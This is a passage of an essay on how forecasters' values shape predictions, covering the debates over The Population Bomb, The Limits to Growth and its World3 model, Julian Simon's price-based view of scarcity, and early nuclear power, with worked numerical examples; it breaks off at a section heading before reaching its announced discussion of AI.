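# Values and Technology Forecasts: The Record from The Limits to Growth to Nuclear Power, and What It Says About AI

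## The disputes and the ways a value can enter a forecast

From the late 1960s to the 1990s, scientists and economists argued in public over whether a growing population would run short of food and raw materials. A second dispute, from 1954 into the 1980s, was over whether nuclear reactors would supply cheap, plentiful electricity and do so safely. In both disputes, one could usually guess what people expected from what they wanted done. For example, people who expected famine wanted fewer births, and those who expected cheap nuclear electricity wanted reactors.

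A forecaster's policy preferences may sometimes shape the forecast, but a match between the two is weak evidence of this on its own, since anyone who sincerely expects a famine will want to prevent it.

### Population and resources, 1968 to the 1990s

In May 1968 Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford entomologist, published *The Population Bomb*, a cheap paperback that eventually sold millions of copies, according to Smithsonian Magazine. His wife Anne Ehrlich wrote it with him, but the publisher insisted on a single name. The book opens with the prediction that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. In the same prologue, Ehrlich called for population control in the United States, through incentives and penalties, or by compulsion if voluntary methods failed. He also wanted Washington to push other countries into programmes that combined population control with agricultural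 development. This outlook is usually called neo-Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus. It holds that growth in population and consumption will outrun food and resources unless something checks it.

A second group reached a similar worry using a computer model. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (1976) dates the start of their work to June 1970, when Jay Forrester of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology addressed a meeting in Bern of the Club of Rome, a private international association concerned with global problems. In March 1972 the project presented its results, which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens published as *The Limits to Growth* (1972). Their model, World3, traced how population, industry, food, resources and pollution might affect one another. They wanted a "global equilibrium", a society that had stopped growing and that, in the summary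 of the Earthbound Report (2010), would be more equal and more free. Economists attacked the book almost at once, and *Foreign Affairs* titled its review "The Computer That Printed Out W\*O\*L\*F\*", as The Nation's *The Limits to Growth* recounts.

The best-known opponent of both books was Julian Simon, a business economist at the University of Illinois and later the University of Maryland. In the 1960s he used his marketing experience to promote birth control, but he then changed sides. In a February 1970 talk he called the population explosion a triumph for mankind and said that whether growth was too fast or too slow was "a value judgment, not a scientific one". By the end of the decade he was campaigning against population control and environmental regulation. Simon was a cornucopian, someone who believes that human invention makes resources more plentiful over time, even as population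 grows. In 1980 he and Ehrlich made a ten-year bet on the prices of five metals. Simon died in 1998, and Ehrlich in March 2026.

### Nuclear power, 1954 to the 1980s

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private American firms to build and run reactors under the supervision of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which oversaw both civilian and military uses of nuclear energy. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, spoke that year of electricity "too cheap to meter". He and his successors wanted a civilian industry, with federal help to get it started. Glenn Seaborg, a Nobel laureate in chemistry who ran the Commission through the 1960s, had much larger ambitions. Daniel Pope writes in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* that Seaborg went to Richland, Washington, in 1968 and urged his audience to plan for a "Nuplex", a cluster of large reactors that would breed their own plutonium fuel and power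 whole industries. American utilities had ordered 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967, and in 1973 President Nixon said that nuclear plants would generate half the country's electricity by 2000.

Opposition began locally. When New York's utility applied in 1962 to build a reactor in Queens, David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, testified that he would not dream of living in the borough if the plant were built. During the 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists, which brought technical credentials, and the famous consumer advocate Ralph Nader joined the opposition. In 1976 the physicist Amory Lovins proposed an alternative, the soft energy path, in which efficiency and small renewable sources would replace large power stations. Most of these people wanted construction to stop, and many wanted the money to go to conservation and solar power. Protesters occupied the Seabrook site in New Hampshire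 in 1977 and Diablo Canyon in California in 1981. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania happened in March 1979, and the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine happened in April 1986.

The audiences for the two disputes overlapped. The publisher of *The Population Bomb* used a page of the paperback to advertise *Perils of the Peaceful Atom*, a book against nuclear power.

### Forecasts and scenarios

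A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a date or a probability that lets somebody check it. A scenario describes what would happen under stated assumptions, without claiming that the assumptions will hold. The OTexts textbook chapter *Scenario forecasting* distinguishes the two by likelihood. A forecast is meant as a likely outcome, while a scenario may be improbable and still be worth writing. Under the definition of *prediction* in the glossary of IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, a projection becomes a forecast once somebody brands it the most likely one. Scenario writers often refuse to do this, and Goeminne and Mutombo note in *The field of scenarios* that many of them avoid probabilities. Some scenarios, which the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) calls normative, contain a value by design because they describe a future to reach or to avoid.

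Ehrlich's book contains both a forecast and a set of scenarios, a few dozen pages apart. The prologue's sentence about the 1970s is clearly a forecast, since it gives a decade and a rough number. Later Ehrlich offers three stories about the years to 1985 and calls them "just possibilities, not predictions". But he largely withdraws that disclaimer in the next sentence, where he writes that the stories describe the kinds of disasters that *will* occur. In two of them, a nuclear war follows the famines. The third, which he presents as cheerful, assumes that as many as half a billion people starve, and he challenges the reader to write a more optimistic one. Because even the mildest story involves death on that scale, the three together work as a forecast, even if no single one does.

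*The Limits to Growth* is a harder case. It describes working out how the world system would behave near its limits as "prediction" only "in the most limited sense of the word", in a passage reproduced on OilfieldWiki. It reports model runs under several sets of assumptions. It also includes a table of how long known reserves would last, which gave oil about 30 years at the 1970 rate of use, and many readers took this for a date of exhaustion. The Conversation rebuts one such reading, a claim in *The Australian* that the Club of Rome had warned that oil, gold, tin and other commodities would run out within 30 years. But *The Limits to Growth* also warns that "A decision to do nothing is a decision to increase the risk of collapse", a line quoted by the Earthbound Report. That is a statement about probability, although it gives no date or number. Even the publisher's blurb for Bardi's *The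 Limits to Growth Revisited*, a book sympathetic to the original, refers to the original's "predictions".

Critics and defenders of The Limits to Growth both have a stake in whether it is called a forecast or a set of scenarios. A missed forecast counts against the authors, but if the book offered scenarios, they can answer that the assumptions did not hold. Donella Meadows blamed bias for the misreadings, and remarked that nobody ever criticized the team's optimistic scenarios as too cheery. She has a point, but the authors also gained from the ambiguity, because readers could be moved by the scenarios as if they were predictions while nobody was committed to a prediction. A fair test has to establish first whether the stated assumptions held, and compare the outcome with the curve only if they did.

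### Four ways in

An invented town helps show where a value can enter a forecast. Its 80,000 people each use 250 litres of water a day, for a total demand of 20 million litres. Its reservoirs can supply 26 million litres a day in a dry year. The council will vote on a new dam, and the town's engineer, who wants it built, has to forecast demand 20 years ahead.

Before she calculates anything, she has to choose what to forecast, and her choice can help one side of the dispute over the dam without involving any error. In the hottest week of July, people use 50% more water than average. Use in that week already stands at 30 million litres, which is more than the reservoirs can sustain for a year, although they can cover a single week from storage. Putting the July figure in the headline, rather than the yearly average, will help the case for the dam. She could also forecast how much water the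 town would save by repairing its leaking mains, which the dam's opponents would much prefer.

Suppose she settles on the yearly average and now needs a growth rate. The town's records are consistent with anything from 1% to 2% a year. At 2%, demand in 20 years would be 20 × 1.02²⁰, or 29.7 million litres a day, and the town would run short. At 1%, it would be 24.4 million, which the town could supply. If new appliances also cut each person's use by 0.5% a year, that figure would fall to 22.1 million. She can defend every one of these assumptions before the council, but her preference influences which ones she chooses, perhaps without her noticing.

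People also have to decide which mistake to risk. Suppose the engineer puts the chance of a shortage at 30%, a shortage would cost the town 120 million dollars, and the dam would prevent it for 30 million. Without the dam, the expected cost is 0.3 × 120, or 36 million, so she votes to build it. Her neighbour accepts these numbers but also counts the farms the dam would flood, which he values at 20 million. That brings his cost of building to 50 million, so he votes against it. They agree on the forecast but disagree about how much the farms matter, which seems to me the healthy version of such a dispute.

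A problem arises if the engineer, because she thinks a shortage is worse than a surplus, publishes a demand figure that she thinks has only a one-in-ten chance of being exceeded and labels it "expected demand". The number then reflects her judgement that a shortage is worse, but the neighbour cannot see this. Philosophers of science discuss this problem as inductive risk.

Ehrlich argued openly from the consequences of being wrong. His last chapter, "What if I'm Wrong?", borrows from Pascal, who held that belief in God was the safe bet. Ehrlich reasoned that if the forecast was right, action would save the world, and if it was wrong, people would still end up "better fed, better housed, and happier". This is a respectable form of argument, but it leaves out most of the harm that acting on a wrong forecast could do. His prologue had allowed for compulsion, and in his cheerful scenario the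 United States stops sending food to India, Egypt and other countries that it considers beyond hope. If those countries were not beyond hope, the policy would kill people whom food aid could have saved.

The last way a value can enter a forecast is through the forecaster's response when it fails. Eight years after the vote, the engineer's 2% growth path puts demand at 23.4 million litres a day, but the meters show 21 million. She can lower her growth rate, or she can explain that the summers have been wet, that a factory is coming, or that her own warning made people save water. The last explanation would make hers a self-defeating forecast, one that leads people to act so that it does not come true. Any of these may be correct, but we would also want to know whether she would have discounted a high reading just as readily because the summers had been dry.

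Later editions of *The Population Bomb* moved the famines from the 1970s to the 1980s (Cambridge Blog, 2017). In *The Population Bomb Revisited* (2009), Ehrlich and Ehrlich judged the book's basic message even more important than it had been forty years earlier. The statistician Paul Murtaugh defended them by arguing that only the timing and severity of the reckoning were uncertain. The NESS (2018) replies that if the argument is only that a finite planet cannot hold an unlimited population, it is true but trivial. I think the reply is right, because the 1968 forecast was entirely about timing and severity and cannot be checked without them.

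### Value-linked and distorted forecasts

The engineer's 2% forecast is value-linked, meaning that its direction matches what its author wants done. It may also be distorted. A distortion is an error that a forecaster would not have made, on the same evidence, with different values. Nobody directly observes what the engineer would have forecast with different values. If demand reaches only 22 million litres, her forecast was wrong. But if the national statistics office had published 2% as its central estimate, and the dam's opponents had used it too, then her liking for the dam probably had little to do with the mistake.

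A forecast can also change a person's values. Someone convinced that famine is coming may start to favour smaller families for that reason, and Ehrlich hoped for this effect. The prologue to a later edition of *The Population Bomb* calls for population control "hopefully through changes in our value system". Simon's forecast also seems to have changed his values, with the opposite result. He credited his doubts to essays of 1967 in which the economists Simon Kuznets and Richard Easterlin found no sign in the historical data that population growth held back economic growth. By his own account, it was not until 1969 that he stood at a war memorial near Washington and asked himself what business he had helping to arrange for fewer people to be born. This order of events suggests that the evidence changed his forecast before his values changed, though his later account of his own conversion should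 be treated with some caution.

A third possibility is that something else produced both. Ecologists study populations that outgrow their food, and economists study how buyers and sellers respond when a good becomes scarce. Either training could give a person a view of the future and a set of policies to match. An employer can do the same. An engineer whose firm builds dams hears mostly from people who need water, and her salary depends on their projects.

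Several kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations. Dated letters and early papers can show whether the value or the forecast came first. If economists who disagree about politics make the same forecast, their training is the likelier cause, but if their forecasts divide along political lines, training cannot fully explain them. Simon was a business economist both when he promoted birth control and when he opposed population control, so his profession alone cannot account for his views. Private conduct is also evidence, as when an engineer campaigns for the dam while betting her own money on low demand. The most direct test would give people identical data, randomly assign them a stake in the answer, and check whether their forecasts diverge. Nobody can run that test on the disputants of 1970, although later studies of forecasters come closer to it.

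Admissions that values influenced a forecast are rarer, and they are hard to interpret. According to Pope, Lilienthal reflected in 1963 that a "resolve that we must prove" the atom had a peaceful use had led to excessive advocacy of nuclear power. The remark suggests that values biased the forecasts, but Lilienthal had also run the agency whose job was to develop the atom, and the remark doesn't show how much of the advocacy came from that resolve and how much from his job. By comparison, utility planners of the same period had watched electricity demand double in the 1950s and again in the 1960s, growing about 7% a year, and they assumed that this growth would continue. In the 1970s it slowed to about 4%. Their error made reactors look more necessary than they were, but a planner with no feelings about reactors could easily have made the same forecast from the same data.

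## The case that growth would run into limits

The utility planners who expected demand to grow by 7% a year saw this as a reason to build, while neo-Malthusians asked how long the earth could sustain similar growth rates. Malthus had argued in 1798 that population grows by multiplication but food production only by addition, so there would eventually be too many people to feed. A historian writing in The Conversation notes that this fear intensified after the Second World War, when better public health let people in poor countries live longer and world population surged.

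According to *The Limits to Growth*, the world's population was about half a billion in 1650 and growing by 0.3% a year, a rate that would double it in nearly 250 years. By 1970 it was 3.6 billion and growing by 2.1% a year, a rate that would double it in 33 years. Medicine had cut death rates, while birth rates had barely fallen. Most of the people who would be parents in 2000 were already alive, so even a quick fall in family size could not level off the population before then.

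William Nordhaus (1992), a Yale economist and one of the fiercest critics of the limits argument, wrote that it found an eager audience because people were already worried about population and pollution in developing countries and, after 1973, about soaring oil prices and slowing growth in rich ones.

### People, affluence and technology

In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich blamed population growth for troubles including India's food crisis, American smog and riots, and the Vietnam War. He thought the usual remedy, better access to family planning, was far too weak. He wrote that "well-spaced children will starve" just as unplanned ones will. Contraception helps couples have the number of children they want, but if they want four, the population will still grow.

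Optimists pointed to the Green Revolution, in which new crop varieties, fertiliser and pesticides were quickly raising harvests. Ehrlich replied that the gains might not last, because the pesticides damaged the environment and weeds and pests would become resistant. If voluntary population control failed, he was prepared to consider compulsory measures, including sterilisation.

Ehrlich thought that affluence and technology mattered as well as population. He and the physicist John Holdren proposed the formula I = P × A × T, where I is a society's impact on its environment, P is its population, A is its affluence (consumption per person), and T is its technology (the impact of each unit of consumption).

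The growth rates of the 1960s show why the formula alarmed people. World industrial output was growing by 7% a year, with population growing by about 2% and output per person by about 5%. If damage per unit of output stayed the same, total damage would double in about ten years. To hold it steady, engineers would have to cut damage per unit by about 6.5% every year. *The Limits to Growth* contains a similar estimate for 2000. If 7 billion people lived as Americans did in 1970, they would put at least ten times the existing pollution load on the environment, so technology would have to remove 90% of the pollution from each unit of consumption to keep the load from rising.

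The formula is true by definition, since T is total impact divided by total consumption. It therefore can't show that population is the main problem. A 10% cut in any of the three factors reduces the impact by 10%, so Ehrlich needed a separate argument for treating population as the key multiplier. The historian in The Conversation uses the formula against him, arguing that if affluence and technology matter as much as population, reducing the population cannot be enough, and reducing affluence would condemn millions of people to poverty. The factors also may not be independent. If a larger population produces more inventors, raising P may lower T, which is roughly what Simon came to believe.

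### The arithmetic of exponential use

The case for limits to raw materials starts from a calculation that most people get badly wrong by intuition. Suppose that a stock of some metal would last S years if people kept using it at today's rate. If use instead grows at a rate r, then after L years people will have consumed (e^(rL) − 1)/r years' worth of today's use. The stock runs out when this equals S, and solving for L gives

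L = ln(1 + rS)/r.

With S = 100 and growth of 3% a year, L = ln(4)/0.03, or about 46 years. If geologists then find enough metal to make the stock five times as large, L becomes ln(16)/0.03, or about 92 years. The larger stock lasts only twice as long because use doubles every 23 years, and the metal used in each doubling period is about equal to all the metal used over the previous history of growth.

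*The Limits to Growth* applies this formula to 19 resources, using figures from the US Bureau of Mines. A few of them are:

| Resource | Growth in use (% a year) | Years left at constant use | Years left if use keeps growing | The same, with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 6.4 | 100 | 31 | 55 |
| Chromium | 2.6 | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Coal | 4.1 | 2,300 | 111 | 150 |
| Copper | 4.6 | 36 | 21 | 48 |
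| Petroleum | 3.9 | 31 | 20 | 50 |

Coal is the most dramatic case. If consumption grows by 4.1% a year, a supply that would otherwise last more than two thousand years runs out in little more than a century. Recycling does not solve the problem either. The Limits to Growth calculated that even if people had recycled all chromium from 1970 on, demand would have exceeded supply in 235 years.

A weakness of these figures is that they are based on known reserves, which are roughly the metal that mining companies have found and can extract at a profit, not all the metal in the ground. Companies have little reason to look for ore that they will not need for a century. *The Limits to Growth* allowed for growth in reserves by including the last column, which multiplies them by five, but that multiple was arbitrary.

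*The Limits to Growth* also includes a more realistic model of a single resource, such as chromium, with enough supply for 400 years at constant use. At first the price stays low because better mining technology makes poorer ores usable. Costs then rise faster than technology can reduce them, the price climbs, and buyers use less or switch to other metals. After 125 years mining has almost stopped, with about 5% of the original supply left and too expensive to extract. Doubling the 1970 reserves adds just 20 years. The model therefore includes the response to high prices that economists would soon accuse the book of ignoring. An economist might describe the result as an orderly switch to substitutes, whereas the book describes a resource reaching its limit. Which description is better depends on how good the substitutes are.

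*The Limits to Growth* concluded that if demand kept growing exponentially, most of the important nonrenewable resources would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years, however optimistic one was about discoveries, substitution or recycling. The arithmetic is hard to fault, but it doesn't establish whether demand for any particular material will keep growing as its price rises, and in the book's own chromium model demand does not keep growing.

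*The Limits to Growth* calculated that farmland would run out sooner. The world had at most 3.2 billion hectares of farmable land, and farmers were already using the better half. Each person needed 0.4 hectares for food and another 0.08 for housing, roads and other uses. At 0.48 hectares each, the land would support about 6.7 billion people, which the population would reach in about 29 years if it grew 2.1% a year. Doubling the yield of every field would allow the population to double only once more, which would take about 30 years.

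Higher yields were also becoming more expensive. To raise world food production by 34% between 1951 and 1966, farmers had increased annual spending on tractors by 63%, annual investment in nitrate fertiliser by 146% and annual pesticide use by 300%. *The Limits to Growth* predicted that the next 34% would cost still more. This argument requires only that each gain cost more than the last, until society has nothing left for anything except food. It does not depend on a fixed stock running out.

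### How World3 works

Separate calculations for copper, coal and farmland leave out how one shortage affects another. A country can grow more food on the same land with more tractors and fertiliser, but making them uses metal and fuel and causes pollution. The team built World3 to model these connections. They listed the causal links, estimated the strength of each, used a computer to calculate their combined effects, and then tested different policies in the model.

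The columnist Brian Hayes translated the original program line by line for American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012). He compares its structure to an oil refinery, with tanks, pipes and valves. The tanks are quantities that build up over time, such as people, farmland, factories, unmined resources and pollution. Flows such as births, deaths, investment and wear fill and drain them. At each step the computer works out

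new level = old level + time step × (inflow − outflow).

The levels then determine the next flows. Of about 150 equations, 12 calculate levels and 21 calculate flows. The rest link the two. For example, the amount of health care affects life expectancy, which affects the number of deaths. The program also contains more than 400 fixed numbers that the team had to estimate.

The model's five sectors are population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. Two loops make the simulated world grow: more people have more children, who later become parents, and more factories produce more output, some of which goes into building more factories. Two opposing loops, deaths and the wearing out of equipment, hold growth back, but in 1970 they were much weaker. The sectors also limit one another. Industry uses up resources, which can never be replenished in the model, and farms need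 industrial capital. Pollution from both industry and agriculture shortens lives and reduces harvests, and people who lack food or medical care die earlier.

A population approaching a limit may level off smoothly, or rise past the limit and fall back, perhaps several times. It may also destroy part of what supports it, as deer do when they overgraze a range and the soil erodes. The team mainly wanted to find out which of these patterns the world would follow. They compared the task to predicting the flight of a ball thrown upwards. Anyone can say that it will slow down, stop and fall, but predicting where it will land takes much more precise information.

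Delay turns growth into overshoot, meaning growth past a sustainable level followed by decline. The best example in *The Limits to Growth* is DDT, a long-lived insecticide that passes from sprayed fields through air and ocean into fish. In a simulation where the world began to reduce its use of DDT in 1970 and stopped completely in 2000, the amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years after the reductions began and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995. If a government waits for proof of harm before it acts, the harm will therefore keep getting worse for years afterward. If the source of the problem is industry growing by 7% a year, industry will also almost double in size in ten years.

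### From the standard run to the stable world

In the standard run, the team kept twentieth-century relationships unchanged and ran the model to 2100. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Herrington, 2021) explains that the simulated decline follows because, as the best resources are used up, industry has to put more and more of its capital into extracting what remains, which leaves less for food, services and new factories.

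Invented numbers show how this can turn growth into decline. Suppose 100 machines produce 30 units of output a year, five machines wear out each year, and building a new one takes one unit. Consumers, farms and hospitals use 20 units and mining uses 2. The remaining 8 units are enough to build eight machines, so the stock grows by three. If poorer ores mean that mining needs 6 units, only 4 remain, and the stock shrinks by one. The next year there is less output to share, and the ores are poorer again. In World3 the same process reduces food production and medical care, and then population falls. Hayes puts the exhaustion of resources in this run at around the middle of the twenty-first century.

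The team tested the obvious objection that the world contains more resources than they had supposed. With twice the resources, industry in the model grows for longer and produces more pollution, which eventually stops growth and kills large numbers of people a few decades after the standard run's decline. The title has *limits* in the plural mainly because removing one limit allows growth to continue only until it reaches another.

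The doubled-resources run makes the argument much harder to dismiss, but it depends on the part of the model the team knew least about. *The Limits to Growth* admits that nobody had measured an upper limit for any pollutant on a global scale, and says "We have no idea" whether natural systems could absorb ten times the current load. The team still had to give the computer a number for the harm that each level of pollution would do. The run therefore shows that plentiful resources could lead to a pollution crisis, but not that the crisis would happen at the level the team chose.

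In other runs, the team added technologies, trying combinations of more efficient resource use, pollution control, higher farm yields and better birth control. With all of these in the 1972 model, growth lasted longer but still ended before 2100 because of the combined effects of eroded land, depleted resources and pollution. Herrington reports that the team made more optimistic technological assumptions for the 2004 edition, and that the rising cost of the technology in that version caused declines but no collapse.

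Only the runs that combined technology with a change in what people wanted avoided a decline. In these runs, couples wanted small families and had perfect birth control, and society limited its industrial output and gave priority to health and education. Population then stabilized, and people remained fairly well off. When the team delayed these policies until 2000, the stable state did not last, and shortages appeared before 2100.

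In its introduction, *The Limits to Growth* draws three conclusions from the runs. The first is that if present trends continue unchanged, growth will reach its limits within a hundred years, and the "most probable result" is a sudden and uncontrollable fall in population and industry. The second is that people can choose a sustainable equilibrium instead. The third is that the sooner they start, the better their chances. The first conclusion is more of a forecast than the book's disclaimers suggest, because it gives a date, 2072, and a likely outcome, though it assumes that present trends continue, which they may not.

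### The critics and the replies

In July 1972 Donella and Dennis Meadows visited the Science Policy Research Unit at the University of Sussex, whose researchers were preparing a critique. Dennis Meadows left thinking they broadly agreed with him. The following year, 13 of them published *Models of Doom*, titled *Thinking About the Future* in Britain. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) recounts the dispute. MacNeil opposes economic growth and thinks the Sussex group did lasting damage, but he quotes both sides at length.

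Two of the Sussex researchers, Cole and Curnow, examined the links between industry, farming and pollution and wrote that, without firm evidence, any relationship in the model "must be arbitrary". They did not blame the MIT team for the poor state of the world's statistics, but they thought the team had claimed more than those statistics could support. The MIT team replied that Sussex had attacked "the straw man of perfection". They had argued in their book that governments were making decisions with consequences for decades and would use some model of the world, even if only a vague one in somebody's head. Their own model was at least written down, so others could find its mistakes.

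That is a good defence of building the model, but a weaker one of relying on its results. Nordhaus made this objection in his 1973 paper "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data". He wrote that without an accurate model, there was no assurance that the method improved on mental models, and that its main product was "a spurious and misleading precision". People often cite the paper against *The Limits to Growth*, but Resilience, a website that defends the limits argument, points out that Nordhaus aimed it specifically at Jay Forrester. The paper criticised World2, the earlier and simpler model that Forrester had sketched on his flight home from the Club of Rome meeting.

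Nordhaus objected, for example, that population in Forrester's model grew faster as people became better off, whereas the record showed births falling as countries became richer. In *The debate on World dynamics*, Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied that he had compared one link in the model, which holds everything else fixed, with data in which food, crowding and living standards all changed together. The objection applied less to World3, because in it people want fewer children as industrial output per person rises. But the complaint about precision applies to both models. Hayes finds huge uncertainties in the numbers that went into World3, and the team never calculated how much they might distort the results.

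In an interview printed in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus credited the MIT team with trying to make explicit and quantitative what had until then been only an impression.

Technology was central to the dispute with Sussex, as Christopher Freeman, who wrote the introduction to *Models of Doom*, said. His group added continuous technical progress to the parts of the model that lacked it, and found that this had the effect of "indefinitely postponing" the catastrophes. The MIT team replied, with some sarcasm, that exponential growth is of course possible if a modeller assumes exponential technologies. They rejected the idea of technology as a "cost free, purely beneficial, miraculous force". They thought it came late and in irregular steps, and depended on what a society decided to pay for.

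The Limits to Growth did account for technology, though critics sometimes claimed otherwise. MacNeil quotes the team's later explanation that the basic model included improvements in health care, birth control, farming, and the discovery and substitution of resources. The team did not think recycling, pollution control and some other technologies were proven enough to spread by themselves, so a user of the model could switch them on at a chosen date, as a single step.

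Cutting pollution per unit of output once can have a very different result from cutting it steadily. Suppose industry grows by 7% a year and engineers make a single cut, to a quarter of the original level. After about 20 years, industry has grown fourfold and total pollution is back where it started. If they instead cut pollution per unit by 6.5% every year, total pollution stays roughly constant.

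The same holds for a metal with 100 years of supply at constant use. If demand for the work it does grows by 3% a year, the supply lasts 46 years. If industry also needs 1% less metal each year to do the same work, use grows by only about 2% a year and the supply lasts 55 years. If it needs 3% less each year, use stays constant and the supply lasts the full 100 years. If it needs 4% less, use shrinks by about 1% a year, and all future use adds up to almost exactly 100 years' worth, so the metal never quite runs out.

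Neither model could show which rate was right. History supported the Sussex group in one respect, because people had been improving their techniques gradually for a long time. But that record does not show that improvement can continue at the required rate in every sector for another century, while the easiest gains disappear. A computer run that assumes steady progress is not evidence for it either. Some of the Sussex group's hopes were optimistic. They thought it "not unreasonable" to expect a breakthrough in fusion power within 30 years, and if fusion came late, they were willing to rely on oil sands and shale.

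Other economists, including Carl Kaysen and Robert Solow, objected that World3 had no price mechanism. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, which gives buyers a reason to use less of it and inventors a reason to replace it. The MIT team had modelled this for chromium, but World3 itself treated all minerals and fuels as a single resource, so it could not represent a switch from a scarce metal to a plentiful one. Herrington replies on their behalf that market prices often leave out damage. Governments still subsidise fossil fuels heavily, and taxes nowhere reflect the full social cost of pollution. This is a good reply about pollution, which polluters can often impose on others for free, but it is much less convincing for copper, whose owners charge for it.

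In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, written for the RAND Corporation, Allen (1975) examined two modified versions of the world model and concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable the model was as a guide to policy.

The Sussex group agreed that exponential growth on a finite planet could not go on forever. But Marie Jahoda, who chaired the project, feared that *The Limits to Growth* would paralyse decision-makers who could still solve urgent problems, and her colleagues thought the greatest need was technical and social development, above all in poor countries. William Page, who wrote the group's chapter on population forecasts, suspected that the MIT figures were too low, a less comforting view than MIT's own.

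### What the authors wanted

*The Limits to Growth* openly describes the kind of society its MIT authors hoped for. In this equilibrium, everyone's basic material needs are met and each person has "an equal opportunity to realize his individual human potential". Population and capital stop growing, but knowledge and the arts can continue to grow, and the book quotes John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century philosopher and economist, in support. Such a steady-state economy maintains its stock of people and equipment without enlarging it.

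*The Limits to Growth* described an ideal society whose social and economic patterns would satisfy people's needs while "minimizing, rather than maximizing, the irreplaceable substances" that each person owns and uses up. It described existing society's apparent goal as "more people with more", and held that the earth could not support it.

*The Limits to Growth* also considered people not yet born. It described conserving resources as "choosing between present benefits and future benefits" and encouraged readers to extend their concern further in space and time. In the foreword, the president of Potomac Associates, the book's publisher, wrote of keeping the planet habitable "for ourselves and our children". The Club of Rome's executive committee added a commentary criticising people for blindly assuming that the environment, or science, would make room for endless expansion.

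These values could have influenced several choices in the model, most clearly the period it covers. Most forecasters of the time looked no more than 30 years ahead, and a World3 run that stopped in 2000 would have shown mostly growth. The team ran the model to 2100, which gave weight to the lives of later generations. The longer period doesn't introduce error by itself, but the estimates become more uncertain with every decade.

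The choice of pollutants also made collapse more likely in World3. The team included only long-lived ones that spread around the world, such as lead, mercury and DDT. Chimney smoke would produce little overshoot, because it clears within days once the owner fits a filter, but these pollutants linger. The Limits to Growth gave the scientific reason that researchers were beginning to understand how these substances behaved. Someone who feared irreversible harm would naturally have chosen to study them too, and the published record cannot show which consideration mattered more.

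The model left out political processes. In the standard run, no government sees trouble coming and changes course, and Jahoda complained that this ignored the purposeful adaptation that happens all the time in real societies. The team meant the run as a warning of what they hoped people would act to prevent. William Behrens later recalled that they had all been optimists who thought they were writing "a prescription for optimism".

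Forrester used the argument to support much harsher policies. As Hayes reports, he recommended to a congressional committee in the 1970s that investment in industry and food production be curtailed to slow population growth. This is hard to reconcile with the MIT authors' wish to meet everyone's basic needs, and it shows that people who accepted much the same model could want very different policies.

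Freeman wrote that the apparent neutrality of a computer model was "as illusory as it is persuasive", and this was also true of his own group's version. The Sussex researchers hoped for development in poor countries and had faith in research, and they chose rates of progress that made both look sufficient. But the dispute was easier to follow than most, because each side had to write its assumptions down as numbers. The Meadowses had also given Sussex the technical reports behind their model.

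## The case that human ingenuity would overcome scarcity

The Sussex group answered World3 by changing its assumptions about technology. Other economists made the more basic objection that people should judge whether metal was running out by its cost, not by estimates of how much was left. Harold Barnett and Chandler Morse had done this in *Scarcity and Growth* (1963), using American records from 1870 to 1957. If farmers and miners use the best land and ores first, each tonne of grain or metal should take more labour and capital to produce over time. Barnett and Morse found that it had taken less, with timber the main exception.

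Julian Simon's *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) became the best-known statement of the cornucopian case. He argued that raw materials had been getting less scarce for as long as anyone had kept records, and that this would continue. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who co-founded the Hudson Institute think tank, had made a similar argument about a much longer period in *The Next 200 Years* (1976).

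### Measuring scarcity by price

In *The Amazing Theory of Raw-Material Scarcity*, the opening chapter of his 1996 edition, Simon argued that if copper became scarcer, buyers would notice a steadily rising price rather than suddenly empty shelves, because traders who foresaw a shortage would store copper to sell later. He reported that the price of copper had fallen since 1800 relative to both American wages and consumer prices. The comparison with wages gives a time price, the hours of work needed to buy a good, and the comparison with consumer prices gives a real price, which is adjusted for general inflation.

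He thought two forces mattered most. Miners move from richer to poorer ores, which raises costs, and they improve their methods, which lowers them. If poorer ores add 1% a year to the real cost of a tonne and better methods take off 2%, a tonne costs about 36% as much after a century. If real wages also grow by 2% a year, its time price falls to about 5% of what it was. Most of that extra fall comes from higher wages, which let workers afford more of almost everything, rather than from any change in copper. The time price is therefore a good measure of what copper costs a worker, but the real price is better evidence about copper itself.

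Simon also pointed out how little Americans spent on raw materials. Farming, mining and other extractive industries accounted for 32% of national output around 1900, 13% in 1957 and 3.7% in 1988. Without food, the 1988 figure was 1.6%. If those minerals and fuels tripled in price and nobody used any less, the extra cost would be 3.2% of national output, which a rich country might make up in a year or two of growth. This reasoning works best for slow changes. It understates the harm from a sudden shortage, because a factory that runs out of fuel also loses the goods it would have made.

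Simon contrasted two ways of forecasting scarcity. An engineer estimates the known stock of a resource and subtracts projected use. An economist extends the past trend if it has a reasonable explanation and there is no convincing reason to expect the future to differ. Simon compared this to predicting the speed of a racehorse, where most people would rather see its past results than a vet's report on its bones. His example of the engineer's mistake was a 1976 forecast by the scientist Earl Cook, who projected a steep rise in the price of mercury. The price soon resumed its long decline.

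The economist's method depends heavily on the answer to its first question, which Simon admitted takes judgement. He thought technology was advancing faster than before, so any break with the past would probably be in his favour. A neo-Malthusian could reply that no earlier century had added billions of people to the planet. A forecaster's values can easily influence this judgement, as they can the choice between 1% and 2% growth in a town's demand for water.

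Simon also argued that today's price already reflects future scarcity. If copper were going to be scarce in 20 years, speculators would buy it now and push the price up. He described current prices as the best guesses of professionals who stake their wealth on being right. But in the Cato Institute's *Natural Resources Aren't Finite* he wrote that "sophisticated traders" expected commodity prices to rise because they wrongly believed the stocks were fixed. If traders make that mistake, it affects the price, which is then a worse guide to the future than he claimed.

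### How a shortage can make a resource cheaper

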